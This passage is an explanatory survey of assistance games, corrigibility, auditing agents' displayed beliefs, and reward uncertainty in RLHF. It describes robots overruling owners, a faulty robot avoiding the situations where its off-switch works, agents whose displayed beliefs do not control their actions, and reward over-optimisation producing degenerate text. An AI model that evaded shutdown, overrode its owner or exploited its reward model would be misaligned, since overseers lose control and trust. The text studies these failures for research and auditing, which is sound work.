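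Asking her lowers the payoff by 100. If she understands that the robot asks only when it has found a danger, a request will make her stop the retrieval. Asking is then worthwhile if the robot thinks the probability that she minds such accidents exceeds 100 / 840, or about 12%. If she treats the request as a routine prompt, she will approve the retrieval based on her +49. The robot can predict this, so it goes ahead without asking, and the stack falls. The accident happens even though the robot knows about the danger and shares her goals, because the interface gave her no reason to treat a request as a warning.

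Over repeated rounds, the supervisor may learn from accidents or from the robot's requests. Tong shows that a robot that always asks when it knows of a danger can do better than one that never asks, even if the supervisor doesn't take the first request into account until the next round. The best policy over many rounds remains unknown. *The Oversight Game* (2025), an earlier model with a similar interface, leaves out uncertainty about preferences and covers only when to use limited human oversight.

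### Reading actions as messages

A robot may also fail to take a correction because of how it interprets what people do. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac study a task in which a human and then a robot each add one block to a stack of two. For shape A, both new blocks have to go at the side. For shape B, one goes at the side and one on top. Each correctly placed block scores +1 and each wrong one −1. The human wants shape A, and the robot gives A a prior probability of b.

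A robot that reads actions literally assumes that the human is simply doing the task. Someone building A has to place the block at the side, whereas someone building B could equally well start with either position. If the human places a block at the side, the likelihood is therefore 1 under A and ½ under B, and Bayes' rule gives

P(A | side) = b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is the highest probability that A can reach after one action, however rational the robot assumes the human to be. If b is below 1/3, the probability of A stays below 1/2. With b = 0.2, it rises only to 1/3, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If the human placed the block on top instead, that would convince the robot that the human wanted B, so the robot builds the wrong shape whatever the human does.

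A robot that reads actions as communicative assumes that the human has anticipated how a literal robot would respond. Suppose that the literal robot sometimes makes mistakes, choosing by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, and that b is still 0.2. Someone who wants B can expect to score 1.76 by starting on top and 1.32 by starting at the side, because starting on top leaves the robot in less doubt. Someone who wants A does better by starting at the side. The best first move now depends on the goal, so if a fully rational human places a block at the side, the robot can infer that the goal is A, however small b was.

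Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies in what they call action-separable games. In these games, each goal has at least one action that signals it and no other goal, and sending the signal does not reduce task value. Their algorithm checks whether a game qualifies, and its running time grows in proportion to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions. They tested it on this small building task. They leave actions that only partly separate the goals to future work. The certainty holds only in the limit of a perfectly rational human.

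Milli and Dragan's finding that the literal interpretation is more robust to error still matters here. With b = 0.2, fully rational players' average scores are as follows.

| How the robot reads actions | Human simply does the task | Human chooses actions to inform the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literally | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| As communicative | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The communicative robot does worse with people who are not trying to inform it, because someone who wants B may happen to start at the side. In this example, it does better overall if more than half of its users choose their actions to inform it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that it also gives people more control, since anyone who knows the convention can get either shape whatever the robot's prior. Designers can test whether users will know the convention.

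### Predicting an override and preventing one

If an agent's belief, its reward formula and its model of human error are all visible, an observer can calculate when the agent will ask and when it will overrule someone. After the ten days of roadworks, the delivery robot's expected regret from the 20-minute route is 0.06 minutes, so it will not ask any question that takes its owner more than about four seconds. An auditor can calculate this from the file before the next trip, and can also calculate that the robot would overrule one objection and accept a second. With an agent trained end to end, testers would have to find such thresholds by trying many situations.

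Predicting an override does not prevent it. A council that wants the robot to stop whenever its owner says so has to require this separately, and can use the posterior to estimate how much reward the requirement would lose. In the off-switch example with p = 0.99 and an error rate of 5%, always deferring loses an average of 0.30 points per decision if the robot's beliefs are correct.

Carey found that such a rule can work even when the reward formula is wrong. If the shutdown order is hard-coded, the human can ask for the safe action and switch off any robot that disobeys. This scores 1 in the 90% of cases where the robot works and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9. The problem returns, however, if a faulty robot can avoid the situations in which the button works. A large reward for shutting down makes the robot switch itself off even when nothing is wrong. If the reward exactly matches what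 the robot would otherwise have earned, even the smallest benefit from avoiding the button will make the robot avoid it.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five standard criteria for accepting correction in every environment where an agent could be switched off, tamper with its reward or cause a catastrophe. The paper proposes several reward functions in strict order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after satisfying the safety rewards. The agent could still use a posterior over what its owner wants to guide the task, but it would not weigh an order to stop against that posterior.

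## Assistance games with learned beliefs: Minecraft and language agents

An agent that can ask questions has to plan over its own future beliefs, because each answer changes the posterior and therefore the best next action. This took a few lines of arithmetic for the delivery robot, but exact planning is intractable in larger tasks, so researchers train neural networks to approximate both the belief and the plan. An auditor then has to check whether such an agent acts on the belief it displays.

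### Planning over beliefs

Once designers fix a human model, an assistance game becomes a POMDP in which θ is the hidden part of the state. A solution must specify an action for every combination of world state and belief, and the number of possible beliefs grows very fast with the number of candidate values of θ. If the delivery robot rounds its probabilities to whole percentages, it can hold 5,151 different beliefs over three candidate weights and roughly 5 × 10²¹ over twenty.

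The problem is harder when the human plays well, because such a person chooses actions partly for their effect on the robot's belief. The likelihood in the robot's update then depends on the person's entire policy. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac report that earlier researchers found an exponentially faster way to compute optimal pairs of policies, but that it is still too slow to run while a robot is working. Their own method avoids this difficulty only in games where a single action can reveal the goal.

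### What an efficient algorithm can guarantee

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, gave the first efficient learning algorithms with a proven guarantee for repeated assistance games. In each of T rounds, the human sees a preference θ and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward between 0 and 1. The assistant finds out how large the reward was but never sees θ, which can change from round to round. The guarantee concerns the quantity

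regret = (1 − 1/e) × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward obtained)

The factor 1 − 1/e is about 0.63. Under the new algorithms this regret grows more slowly than T, so the average reward eventually reaches at least 63% of what the best pair would have earned. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall from that level after 10,000 rounds is about 0.1 per round, or about 0.01 if the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the human announce a change of plan.

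Suppose the delivery robot's owner has five buttons and ten possible needs, and the robot knows ten delivery plans. There are almost a trillion pairs of policies. But once the robot has assigned a plan to each button, the owner's best policy is to press the button whose plan suits the current need. That leaves only the choice of five plans, which has diminishing returns because an extra plan adds less when the others already serve most needs. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues could therefore build on existing algorithms for such problems, which achieve the 63%.

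The button example also shows why a better factor is unlikely. Choosing five plans that together serve as many needs as possible is the maximum coverage problem, and Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 63% of the optimum is NP-hard. An efficient assistance algorithm with a better factor would exceed this limit, so none exists if RP ≠ NP, a standard conjecture in complexity theory. This is a worst-case result, and particular games can be much easier.

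The guarantee covers separate short rounds with finite lists of preferences and actions. It also requires the human to follow the algorithm written for them, which real owners will not do. The preferences must not react to the players' moves. If they do, the players in a game with three preferences and two signals can score at least a sixth of a point per round less than the best fixed pair. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open the case of one long task with a single fixed preference, which is the usual situation when someone wants help.

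An auditor would gain little from such an assistant because it has no posterior over θ to inspect. It keeps a separate learning routine for each human action and adjusts that routine to the rewards received. The 63% guarantee is also a weak bound on losses. If an operator scores a trip as 1 minus the minutes lost divided by 100, and the best pair of policies loses 10 minutes per trip, the guarantee permits an average loss of 43 minutes.

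### A Minecraft assistant with a belief head

Laidlaw and colleagues had already attempted the long task in 2025, without a proof. Their assistance game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier ones had fewer than 20. A human and an assistant build a house in a simplified Minecraft world with 1,100 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Only the human can see the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block scores +1, and each wrong one scores −1. An episode can last 1,500 steps.

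Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for training a network end to end. Early in training, most blocks that the assistant places are wrong, so it learns to build almost nothing. The best of many variants built 7.2% of the house. It was rewarded only for its own blocks, which they warn could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by keeping the human from building. When they also trained this variant to predict the goal, its share fell to 2.8%; adding a goal prediction is of little use if the assistant doesn't plan with it.

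AssistanceZero, their own algorithm, separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with tree search. AlphaZero can search because it knows the rules and the score. The Minecraft assistant knows neither which blocks will score nor what the human will do next, so its network has to predict both. The network takes in the history of the episode and has four outputs, called heads:

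- The policy head gives a probability for each action the assistant could take.
- The value head estimates the total reward still to come.
- The belief head gives, for each position, the probability of each block type in the finished house.
- The human-action head predicts the human's next action.

The search simulates possible futures:

1. From the current history, select an assistant action, favouring those that did well in earlier simulations, that the policy head considers likely, or that the search has rarely tried.
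2. Draw a human action from the human-action head.
3. Work out the new state of the building, and use the belief head to estimate the reward.
4. Repeat until the simulation reaches a new history, and let the value head estimate the rest.
5. Use the result to update the estimated value of every action on the path.

After many simulations, the assistant favours the actions that the search selected most often. The belief matters in step 3. Suppose the belief head gives an empty position a 70% probability of stone, 20% of air and 10% of wood. The expected reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4 for placing stone there and −0.8 for placing wood. If only the immediate reward counts, a block is worth placing when its probability is above one half.

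Training repeats this search in many parallel episodes and adjusts the network to reduce a loss with five terms:

λ₁ KL(search policy ‖ policy head) + λ₂ (predicted value − reward collected)² − λ₃ log p(θ | h) + λ₄ KL(new belief ‖ old belief) − λ₅ log p(a_H | h)

Here h is the history, θ the true house and a_H the human's actual next action. The designers choose the weights λ. The first term trains the policy head to imitate the results of the search. The second and fifth terms train the value head and the human-action head.

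The third term trains the belief head to approximate the posterior that Bayes' rule would give, with the training houses as the prior and the simulated human as the likelihood. If a position should hold stone, the penalty is 0.36 when the head gave stone a probability of 0.7, and 2.30 when it gave 0.1. This works because the average penalty is lowest when the head's probabilities match the frequencies that occur after each history. Nobody has to write the prior or the likelihood as a formula, which makes the method practical but also means there is no formula to dispute.

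The belief head tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, so the fourth term penalises it for moving away from the predictions it made when the data were collected. Without this term, the assistant built 18% of the house instead of 25%, although the margins of error overlap. An assistant with no memory of earlier steps did not help at all.

### Eighteen episodes of human building

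The belief head can interpret behaviour correctly only if the simulated human behaves like a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 episodes of five people building houses. In half of them the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the plan. They used these recordings to develop and compare eight human models, four of which appear here.

| Human model | Error in predicting people who build alone (cross entropy) | House finished after 10 minutes |
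|---|---|---|
| Trained for reward with PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| Trained for reward with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of all recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The PPO model approximates Boltzmann rationality, the standard assumption in Bayesian IRL, and it was the worst predictor. With natural logarithms, a uniform guess among 20,000 actions would score 9.9. One problem is that both models trained for reward build much faster than people do. The imitation model predicts single actions best, but its small errors accumulate, and it finishes only half as much as people do in ten minutes. The combined model, piKL, searches for rewarding actions while staying close to the imitation model's predictions. Assistants trained with piKL as the human model also worked best with the other human models, so Laidlaw and colleagues chose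 piKL for their main comparison.

This choice improves the assistant's predictions but makes the human model harder to audit, because its assumptions about people are spread through a network. That network was trained on five builders, four of whom already knew the game. An auditor can still test it by comparing its predictions with new recordings, which should include kinds of people missing from the original 18 episodes.

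### Results with simulated and real partners

The first comparison used an imitation-based human model and 1,000 episodes with houses that the assistants had not seen in training.

| Assistant | Share built by the assistant | Human's building actions | House finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 | 70.8% |
| PPO, basic version | 0.0% | 203 | 71.6% |
| PPO, best variant | 7.2% | 191 | 74.1% |
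| AssistanceZero | 27.0% | 158 | 79.8% |
| AssistanceZero, search switched off after training | 27.3% | 158 | 80.2% |

In a second comparison, with the piKL human, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and saved the human about 65 actions. An assistant trained by imitation, the way developers first train chatbots, built 2.9%. It learned from 10,000 simulated episodes and then from recordings of the experienced helper, and Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of settings to improve it. They did not test full RLHF because a single move in Minecraft is hard to judge on its own.

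Sixteen people then played with the assistants. Each built the same house five times, once for practice and then in four conditions in varying order, without being told what kind of assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1 for helpfulness on average, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and an expert human 4.0. The 90% confidence intervals extend 0.3 to 0.5 points either way, which is less than the gap between AssistanceZero and either of the others. People also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than when they worked alone.

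Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. A good belief update would produce this behaviour, but the behaviour alone does not show that the belief head was involved.

### What the belief head leaves out

An auditor can easily read the belief head's output at any position and see, for example, that the assistant assigns stone a 70% probability there. But the head gives a separate distribution for each position, not a joint posterior over houses.

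Suppose a wall has 100 blocks and the human wants it either all in stone or all in wood, with equal probability. The belief head shows 50% stone and 50% wood at each position. Someone who treated the positions as independent would expect a mix of the two, and would give an all-stone wall a probability of less than one in 10³⁰ when the correct probability is one half.

This does not affect average rewards. The score adds up over blocks, so building the wall in stone has an expected reward of zero on either reading. But the two readings give different bounds on the loss. In reality the assistant would either gain or lose 100 points, whereas with independent blocks the total would lie between −20 and +20 with a probability of 96%. An operator who computed a value at risk from the displayed numbers would badly underestimate it.

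The network may still have learned that the blocks match. If the human places one stone block, the belief head can raise the probability of stone along the whole wall at the next step. An auditor could recover part of the missing information by giving the network invented histories and recording which probabilities change together. The auditor should also measure calibration, since the main results measure only how much the assistant built.

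A more serious gap is that the deployed assistant can work without using its belief head at all. The last row of the results shows that switching off the search made no difference to performance, because the policy head had already learned to imitate it. Laidlaw and colleagues welcomed this result because it ruled out extra computing at run time as the reason for the advantage over PPO. The four heads share one network, but the policy head does not take the belief head's output as input. The assistant could therefore display a 90% probability of wood and place stone, and nothing in its program would prevent this.

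### Editing the belief

To rule this out, an auditor has to change the belief, keep everything else the same, and see whether the action changes accordingly. Checking that actions usually agree with the displayed belief is not enough, because both heads learned from the same episodes and will tend to agree in familiar situations even if neither affects the other.

The test is simple for the delivery robot. With its stored average weight of 12.9, it takes a 12-minute detour to avoid a close pass. If the auditor overwrites the file to make the robot certain that w = 5, it should no longer take that detour.

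With AssistanceZero's search running, the auditor could replace stone with wood in the belief head's output and check whether the assistant starts placing wood. The replacement has to apply throughout the search tree because the search uses a new belief at each simulated step. Even then, the edit might have only a limited effect, because the policy head still influences which actions the search tries and the value head still estimates later rewards from the unedited network.

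With the search off, editing the belief head's output has no effect, so the auditor would have to intervene earlier, in the shared network. One way is to find a change to the network's internal activity that switches the belief head's prediction from stone to wood, then check whether the policy head's output changes too. A random change of the same size could serve as a control, as could an edit to the belief about a distant part of the house. If the belief changes but the action does not, the displayed numbers are no basis for predicting the assistant's behaviour.

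No published study appears to have run this test on AssistanceZero, but related experiments have been done on other systems. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined an agent trained end to end on box-pushing puzzles. The researchers found internal representations of its planned moves and edited them to discourage a short route, which made the agent take a longer one. So a network without a separate planner can have internal plans, and editing them can change its behavior, although a plan is different from a belief about what someone else wants.

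*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) is closer in subject, but it reports a change in a model's predictions about other agents rather than in its own choice of action. The model predicts where other agents are heading and keeps an entry for what each agent believes about possible destinations. In episodes with unfamiliar agents, marking the agent's goal as closed in that entry lowered the predicted probability of that goal by 2.4 percentage points. The effect was reliable but small.

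The most detailed evidence comes from *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested the open-weight language model gpt-oss-20b in a small grid with a key and a locked door. The researchers decoded the model's beliefs about its situation from its internal activity and inferred from its choices how much it valued each square. The belief-action gap is how much less valuable the chosen action is than the best action under the decoded belief. This gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268 when the model reasoned before acting, even though its position became harder to decode. The estimate is rough, because the inferred values predicted only 45% of unseen actions. In three clear failures, however, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but walked into it anyway.

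Okcu and colleagues also intervened by adding a sentence to the model's reasoning claiming that its second choice was correct. The model switched to that choice every time its confidence in the first was below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases when its confidence was at least 95%. Editing its internal activity in a direction associated with another action produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than editing it in a random direction did. Replacing the whole internal state over the last 12 words or word fragments did so in 20.8%. These edits targeted actions, not beliefs, and Okcu and colleagues caution that stronger edits might succeed. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that information an auditor can decode controls behaviour.

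*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more success. Amplifying the internal representation of a belief that the model had not selected shifted its decision in the expected direction significantly more often than chance, and could flip the final answer even when the written text stayed the same. The two results suggest that the outcome depends on the model, the task and where the edit is made, so each agent needs its own test.

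### Goals in plain language

Beliefs are easier to edit in language agents, which can store them as text. The current (2026) version of *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, from a team at MIT, extends assistance games to conversations in which nobody can list the possible goals in advance. In this "open-universe assistance game", θ is a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change. Someone may begin with "buy cake ingredients", narrow this down to a vanilla cake for 12, and later add that it must contain no dairy. The reward is the number of current goals the agent has satisfied.

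This definition gives all goals equal weight, so avoiding dairy counts as much as finding a favourite brand of flour, even if the person is allergic to dairy.

The team's system, GOOD, updates its list after each round of dialogue. A language model proposes new sets of goals, including some that the user has only implied, and removes sets that no longer seem plausible. In the version with explicit probabilities, the model then compares the sets in pairs. A winning set gets two win points and the losing set two loss points. If both seem equally likely, each gets a win, and if both seem equally unlikely, each gets a loss. The score of a set with α win points and β loss points is

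α / (α + β)

GOOD treats this as the mean of a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent an uncertain success rate. It forwards the sets with a high enough mean and a low enough variance. A set that wins three comparisons and loses one has α = 6 and β = 2, so its mean is 0.75 and its variance is 0.021.

The 0.75 is a win rate, not a posterior probability, and the scores of competing sets do not add up to one. Repeating the same comparisons with the same results would give α = 12 and β = 4 and reduce the variance to 0.011, even though the user had said nothing new. The numbers are useful for ranking, but an auditor should not put them into a formula for value at risk.

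The team tested the ranking separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. In one version, the 20 candidates were five answers in four wordings each, so the correct answer was always included. Pairwise comparison ranked it first every time, while asking a model directly for the likeliest candidate, or for a distribution, succeeded 56% to 63% of the time. In the other version, the system had to generate ten candidates itself. Its accuracy fell to 33%, about the same as the other ranking methods and slightly below the 37% of a model that simply answered the question. These were quiz questions, not conversations with users, but they show that the weakness lies in generating candidates, because a ranking method can't choose a goal that was never proposed.

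In shopping, household robotics and two kinds of coding task, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat agents that worked from the full conversation or a summary of it. This is a generous standard, since a user would have to choose the version in advance. Each round also cost somewhat more with GOOD. The differences were smallest in shopping, where many baskets would satisfy the same person. Language models simulated the users and scored the outcomes. In a small check, human and model ratings of the outcomes correlated at 0.99 for part of the shopping task and 0.85 for part of the robot task.

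GOOD also received much higher scores for interpretability, a gap the team says is expected by design. The score measures whether a judge can trace each action to the displayed goals, and it explicitly penalises systems that display none. Tracing an action to the list of goals also doesn't establish that the list caused it. The part of GOOD that chooses actions receives the dialogue as well as the list, so it could choose them based on the user's words alone.

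An auditor could easily run the editing test here by deleting "no dairy" from the list, or replacing it with "no nuts", and seeing what the agent puts in the basket. The original request would still be in the dialogue, so the auditor should also run the test with that request removed. If the agent follows the dialogue whenever the two conflict, the list does not control its choices.

### Weights that decide when to ask

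*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) connects the belief to the decision more tightly. Its system, REVOIR, also keeps a weighted list of possible intentions in plain language. A single language model proposes the intentions, scores how well each fits the conversation, simulates the user's answers and rates how good an action would be under each intention. REVOIR then compares the net benefit of acting now with that of asking first, as the delivery robot did.

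Suppose a user orders an omelette, and REVOIR gives a weight of 0.7 to ordinary milk and 0.3 to a dairy-free substitute. The right choice is worth 1, the wrong choice is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.1. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 and asking has a value of 0.9, so the system asks. If an auditor changes the weights to 0.95 and 0.05, the expected value of acting rises to 0.95, and the system should act without asking. Here the program determines the effect of an edit, at least for the choice between asking and acting.

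The weights have less effect on what the system does once it acts. In the question-answering experiments, REVOIR generated only one answer at a time, so the calculation could determine whether to give that answer but not which of several to give. REVOIR also considered only five intentions at once. An auditor can read the calculation line by line, but its weights and predicted rewards depend on a language model whose judgement needs separate testing.

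Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on household cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as serving drinks first. REVOIR satisfied 56% of unfamiliar users' preferences when it had examples of other users, and 49.5% without them. A model trained to ask good questions reached 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about six points higher than an agent that always asked, which suggests that how an agent uses the answers matters as well as how many it collects.

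When users could correct a wrong answer with little effort, REVOIR asked fewer questions and relied on corrections, as the theory of assistance games predicts. None of the other methods reduced its total number of questions and corrections. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer questions the more effort they spent on reasoning, and seem to have used that effort to refine an answer to their first interpretation. All the users in these experiments were simulated, and testing with real people remains future work. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did make the test more realistic by giving REVOIR an internal model of the user that differed from the simulator. REVOIR also plans only one question ahead, so it may miss a question that is valuable only in combination with a second one.

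### Training language models to assist

REVOIR and GOOD add a belief to existing language models without training them. Laidlaw and colleagues sketched how developers could instead train a language model in an assistance game. Chat messages would be the actions, and a large collection of written task descriptions would supply θ. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant trained this way would have reason to ask when a request was unclear. It would gain less from appearing successful than under RLHF, because the judge would be given the real task. For coding, the goal could be a set of tests, some hidden from the user.

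Nobody appears to have published the complete method yet, but researchers have built parts of it. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) trains language models to play the user, using real conversations and a short description of what each user wanted. The descriptions give only the overall aim, because this worked better than giving the model no aim or a complete specification. Such a model could play the human in an assistance game, as piKL did in Minecraft.

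*Mind2Dialogue* (2026) simulates users whose beliefs and goals change during a conversation. A teacher model sees this hidden state and writes suitable replies, and a student model learns to produce them from the conversation alone. The student has to infer what the user wants to imitate the teacher well, but this training gives it no belief head, so whatever it infers stays inside the network. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and leave the important decisions to the person. The assistant doesn't try to infer the person's goal, so an auditor would have no belief about the user to check.

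Researchers have also begun to study what ordinary chatbots represent about their users. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Chen and colleagues built a dashboard in 2024 that decodes a chatbot's assumptions about the user's age, gender, education and social status, and lets users watch these assumptions change and correct them. The dashboard helped people notice biased answers and feel more in control. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) extracts a compact representation of the user from three open-weight language models, decodes 13 attributes from it and uses it to steer the models' answers.

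These tools already let people both read and edit, but they cover who the user is, not what the user wants. A dashboard for goals would have to display something like "70% wants the cheapest flight, 30% the fastest" and let the user change the numbers. If the user lowered the cheapest option to 5% and the recommended flight stayed the same, this belief-editing test would show that editing the display had no effect on the recommendation.

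## Reward uncertainty in language-model training

Some developers use an intermediate design, with a distribution over rewards only during training. The reward model in RLHF estimates the uncertainty of each score, and training gives less credit to uncertain scores. The finished language model runs without the reward model, so it has no reward distribution that a user could read or edit. Developers use the uncertainty to stop training from exploiting the reward model's mistakes, which is a narrower purpose than it has in an assistance game.

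### How training exploits a reward model

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so it overrates some answers, and a policy trained against it for long enough tends to produce those answers. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns et al., 2024) gives an extreme example. When asked to name a company that gives back to the community, an over-trained model repeated phrases about ensuring integrity, compliance and quality until the text made no sense. The reward model used in training scored this answer at 7.1, while a larger and more reliable one scored it at −0.9.

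This is over-optimisation: the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward starts to fall. To measure it, researchers need a true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labels the comparisons that train a smaller "proxy" reward model, and later judges the policy. In reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed the curve

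gold reward = d × (a − b log d), with d = √KL(trained model ‖ original model)

The constants a and b depend on the size of the proxy and its data set. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and then falls. Gao and colleagues found that the usual KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold reward at a given KL. The penalty limits how far training goes but does not steer it away from answers that the proxy overrates.

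### Ensembles and their shared mistakes

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random seed. They measured uncertainty by how much the k models disagreed about an answer, and subtracted a penalty:

variance = (1/k) Σ (Rᵢ − mean)²

penalised reward = mean − λ × variance

They also tried using the lowest of the five scores. The rules can rank answers differently, as three invented answers show.

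| Scores from five reward models | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 1 | 6.6 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Averaging prefers the first answer to the second despite the one very low score. The two cautious rules prefer the second.

The proxies had 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion and the gold model 7 billion. One test used best-of-n sampling, in which the system generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score. With 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The cautious rules led to no over-optimisation even with 12,500 answers per prompt, but averaging led to some when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules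 also needed a small KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

The third answer in the table shows the weakness of this approach. If all five models overrate an answer equally, the variance is zero and no rule corrects the score. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that this happens in practice, using human preference data and reward models of 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Ensembles worked better when each member had its own pretraining. On a summarisation task, answers chosen by the largest such ensemble beat the original model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model.

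Even the more varied ensembles shared some mistakes. Lists made up about 8% of answers in the helpfulness data, but about half of the policy's answers after training. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models disagree about borderline cases but extrapolate in the same wrong direction when answers are unlike the training data. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a growing ensemble converges to the policy that is best for its members' average reward. Adding members therefore averages out independent errors but does not remove a shared bias.

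The variance across the ensemble can also be misleading, because comparisons do not fix the zero point of each member's scores. One member could score every answer to a prompt 10 points higher than another and still agree with it on every comparison. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by pulling the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero. An auditor should check for such a step before treating variance as disagreement.

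### A bell curve around one reward model

Yang and colleagues derive the uncertainty from a single reward model. They start from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and trains only a small correction, W = W₀ + BA, where B and A contain far fewer numbers than W₀. After training, a Laplace approximation fits a bell curve with covariance Σ around the adapter's weights. The variance of the score for prompt x and answer y is then

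Λ(x, y) = gᵀ Σ g

where g lists how much the score changes with each adapter weight. The variance is high when a score depends on weights that the comparisons left uncertain. The penalised reward is either r − k√Λ or r − kΛ, and the designer chooses k.

The proxy had 70 million parameters, the policy 1.4 billion and the gold model 7 billion. In best-of-n sampling with an ordinary reward model, the gold reward eventually fell, and both penalties reduced the drop. Combining the method with an ensemble worked better. However, the formula for the combination assumes that the members' errors are independent, so that the average of five equally uncertain members has a fifth of the variance of one. If the members share the same error, averaging does not reduce the variance, so the penalty would be too small for the shared mistakes that Eisenstein's team found.

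### Variational Bayesian IRL for language models

Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, apply Bayesian IRL itself to text. They adapt AVRIL, Chan and van der Schaar's fast variational method. The text so far is the state, and the next token, a word or part of one, is the action. The reward model outputs a bell curve for the reward at each step:

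R(y₁, …, yₜ₊₁) ~ N(μₜ, σₜ²)

Training makes preferred texts more likely and rejected ones less likely, while keeping the rewards consistent with the action values.

The reward models were small, with 117 and 140 million parameters, and the policy was the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. On helpfulness data, the smaller reward model identified the preferred answer 72.4% of the time, compared with 69.4% for a standard reward model. On harmlessness data, the difference was only 0.25 percentage points. After reinforcement learning, the resulting policy won 18.5% of summarisation comparisons with a policy trained using the standard reward model and lost 15.2%. On helpfulness, 97% of comparisons were ties.

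This method maximises the mean reward without penalising uncertainty, so σₜ has no direct effect on the policy. Cai and colleagues interpret their higher win rates as a sign of less reward hacking, but they did not track a gold reward as optimisation increased or test whether σₜ was calibrated. On small grids, AVRIL's reported uncertainty depended heavily on one adjustable weight. The results from Cai and colleagues therefore support the claim that the method estimates the reward somewhat better, but not that its posterior is trustworthy.

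### How large a penalty should be

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the main ensemble rules are versions of one formula:

cautious reward = −τ log( average of exp(−r/τ) )

The average is over the reward distribution. The formula can be read as letting an adversary shift probability towards low rewards, with a penalty that grows with the size of the shift and is scaled by τ. A very large τ gives the mean, and a τ close to zero gives the lowest score. If the distribution is normal, the formula becomes μ − σ²/(2τ), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2τ).

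For the scores 8, 8, 8, 8 and 1, the cautious reward is 6.2 at τ = 10, 2.6 at τ = 1 and 1.8 at τ = 0.5. The bell-curve version gives −1.2 at τ = 0.5, which is below all five scores. With only five models, the variance estimate also has a typical error of about 71%.

The same work derives a Bayesian rule with the opposite sign, μ + σ²/(2τ), under which uncertainty raises the reward. The derivation treats good outcomes as something to infer and does not allow for a hostile worst case. The posterior alone therefore does not determine the penalty. Developers also have to decide how cautious to be, so an auditor should ask for the value of τ or λ as well as the posterior.

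### Results from larger models

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating uncertainty on language models with up to 32 billion parameters, although it tests adapter ensembles and dropout only up to 4 billion. The simplest Bayesian method puts a posterior on the last layer alone:

uncertainty = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

Here z is the network's internal summary of the prompt and answer, and H records the directions in which the training comparisons provided information. This method ranked highest in most settings but not all. Methods that keep the network frozen did considerably better when it had already been trained as a reward model. Improvements diminished as models got larger, which the study attributes to overconfidence in larger models. The study did not train any policies, so it does not show whether better uncertainty estimates reduce over-optimisation.

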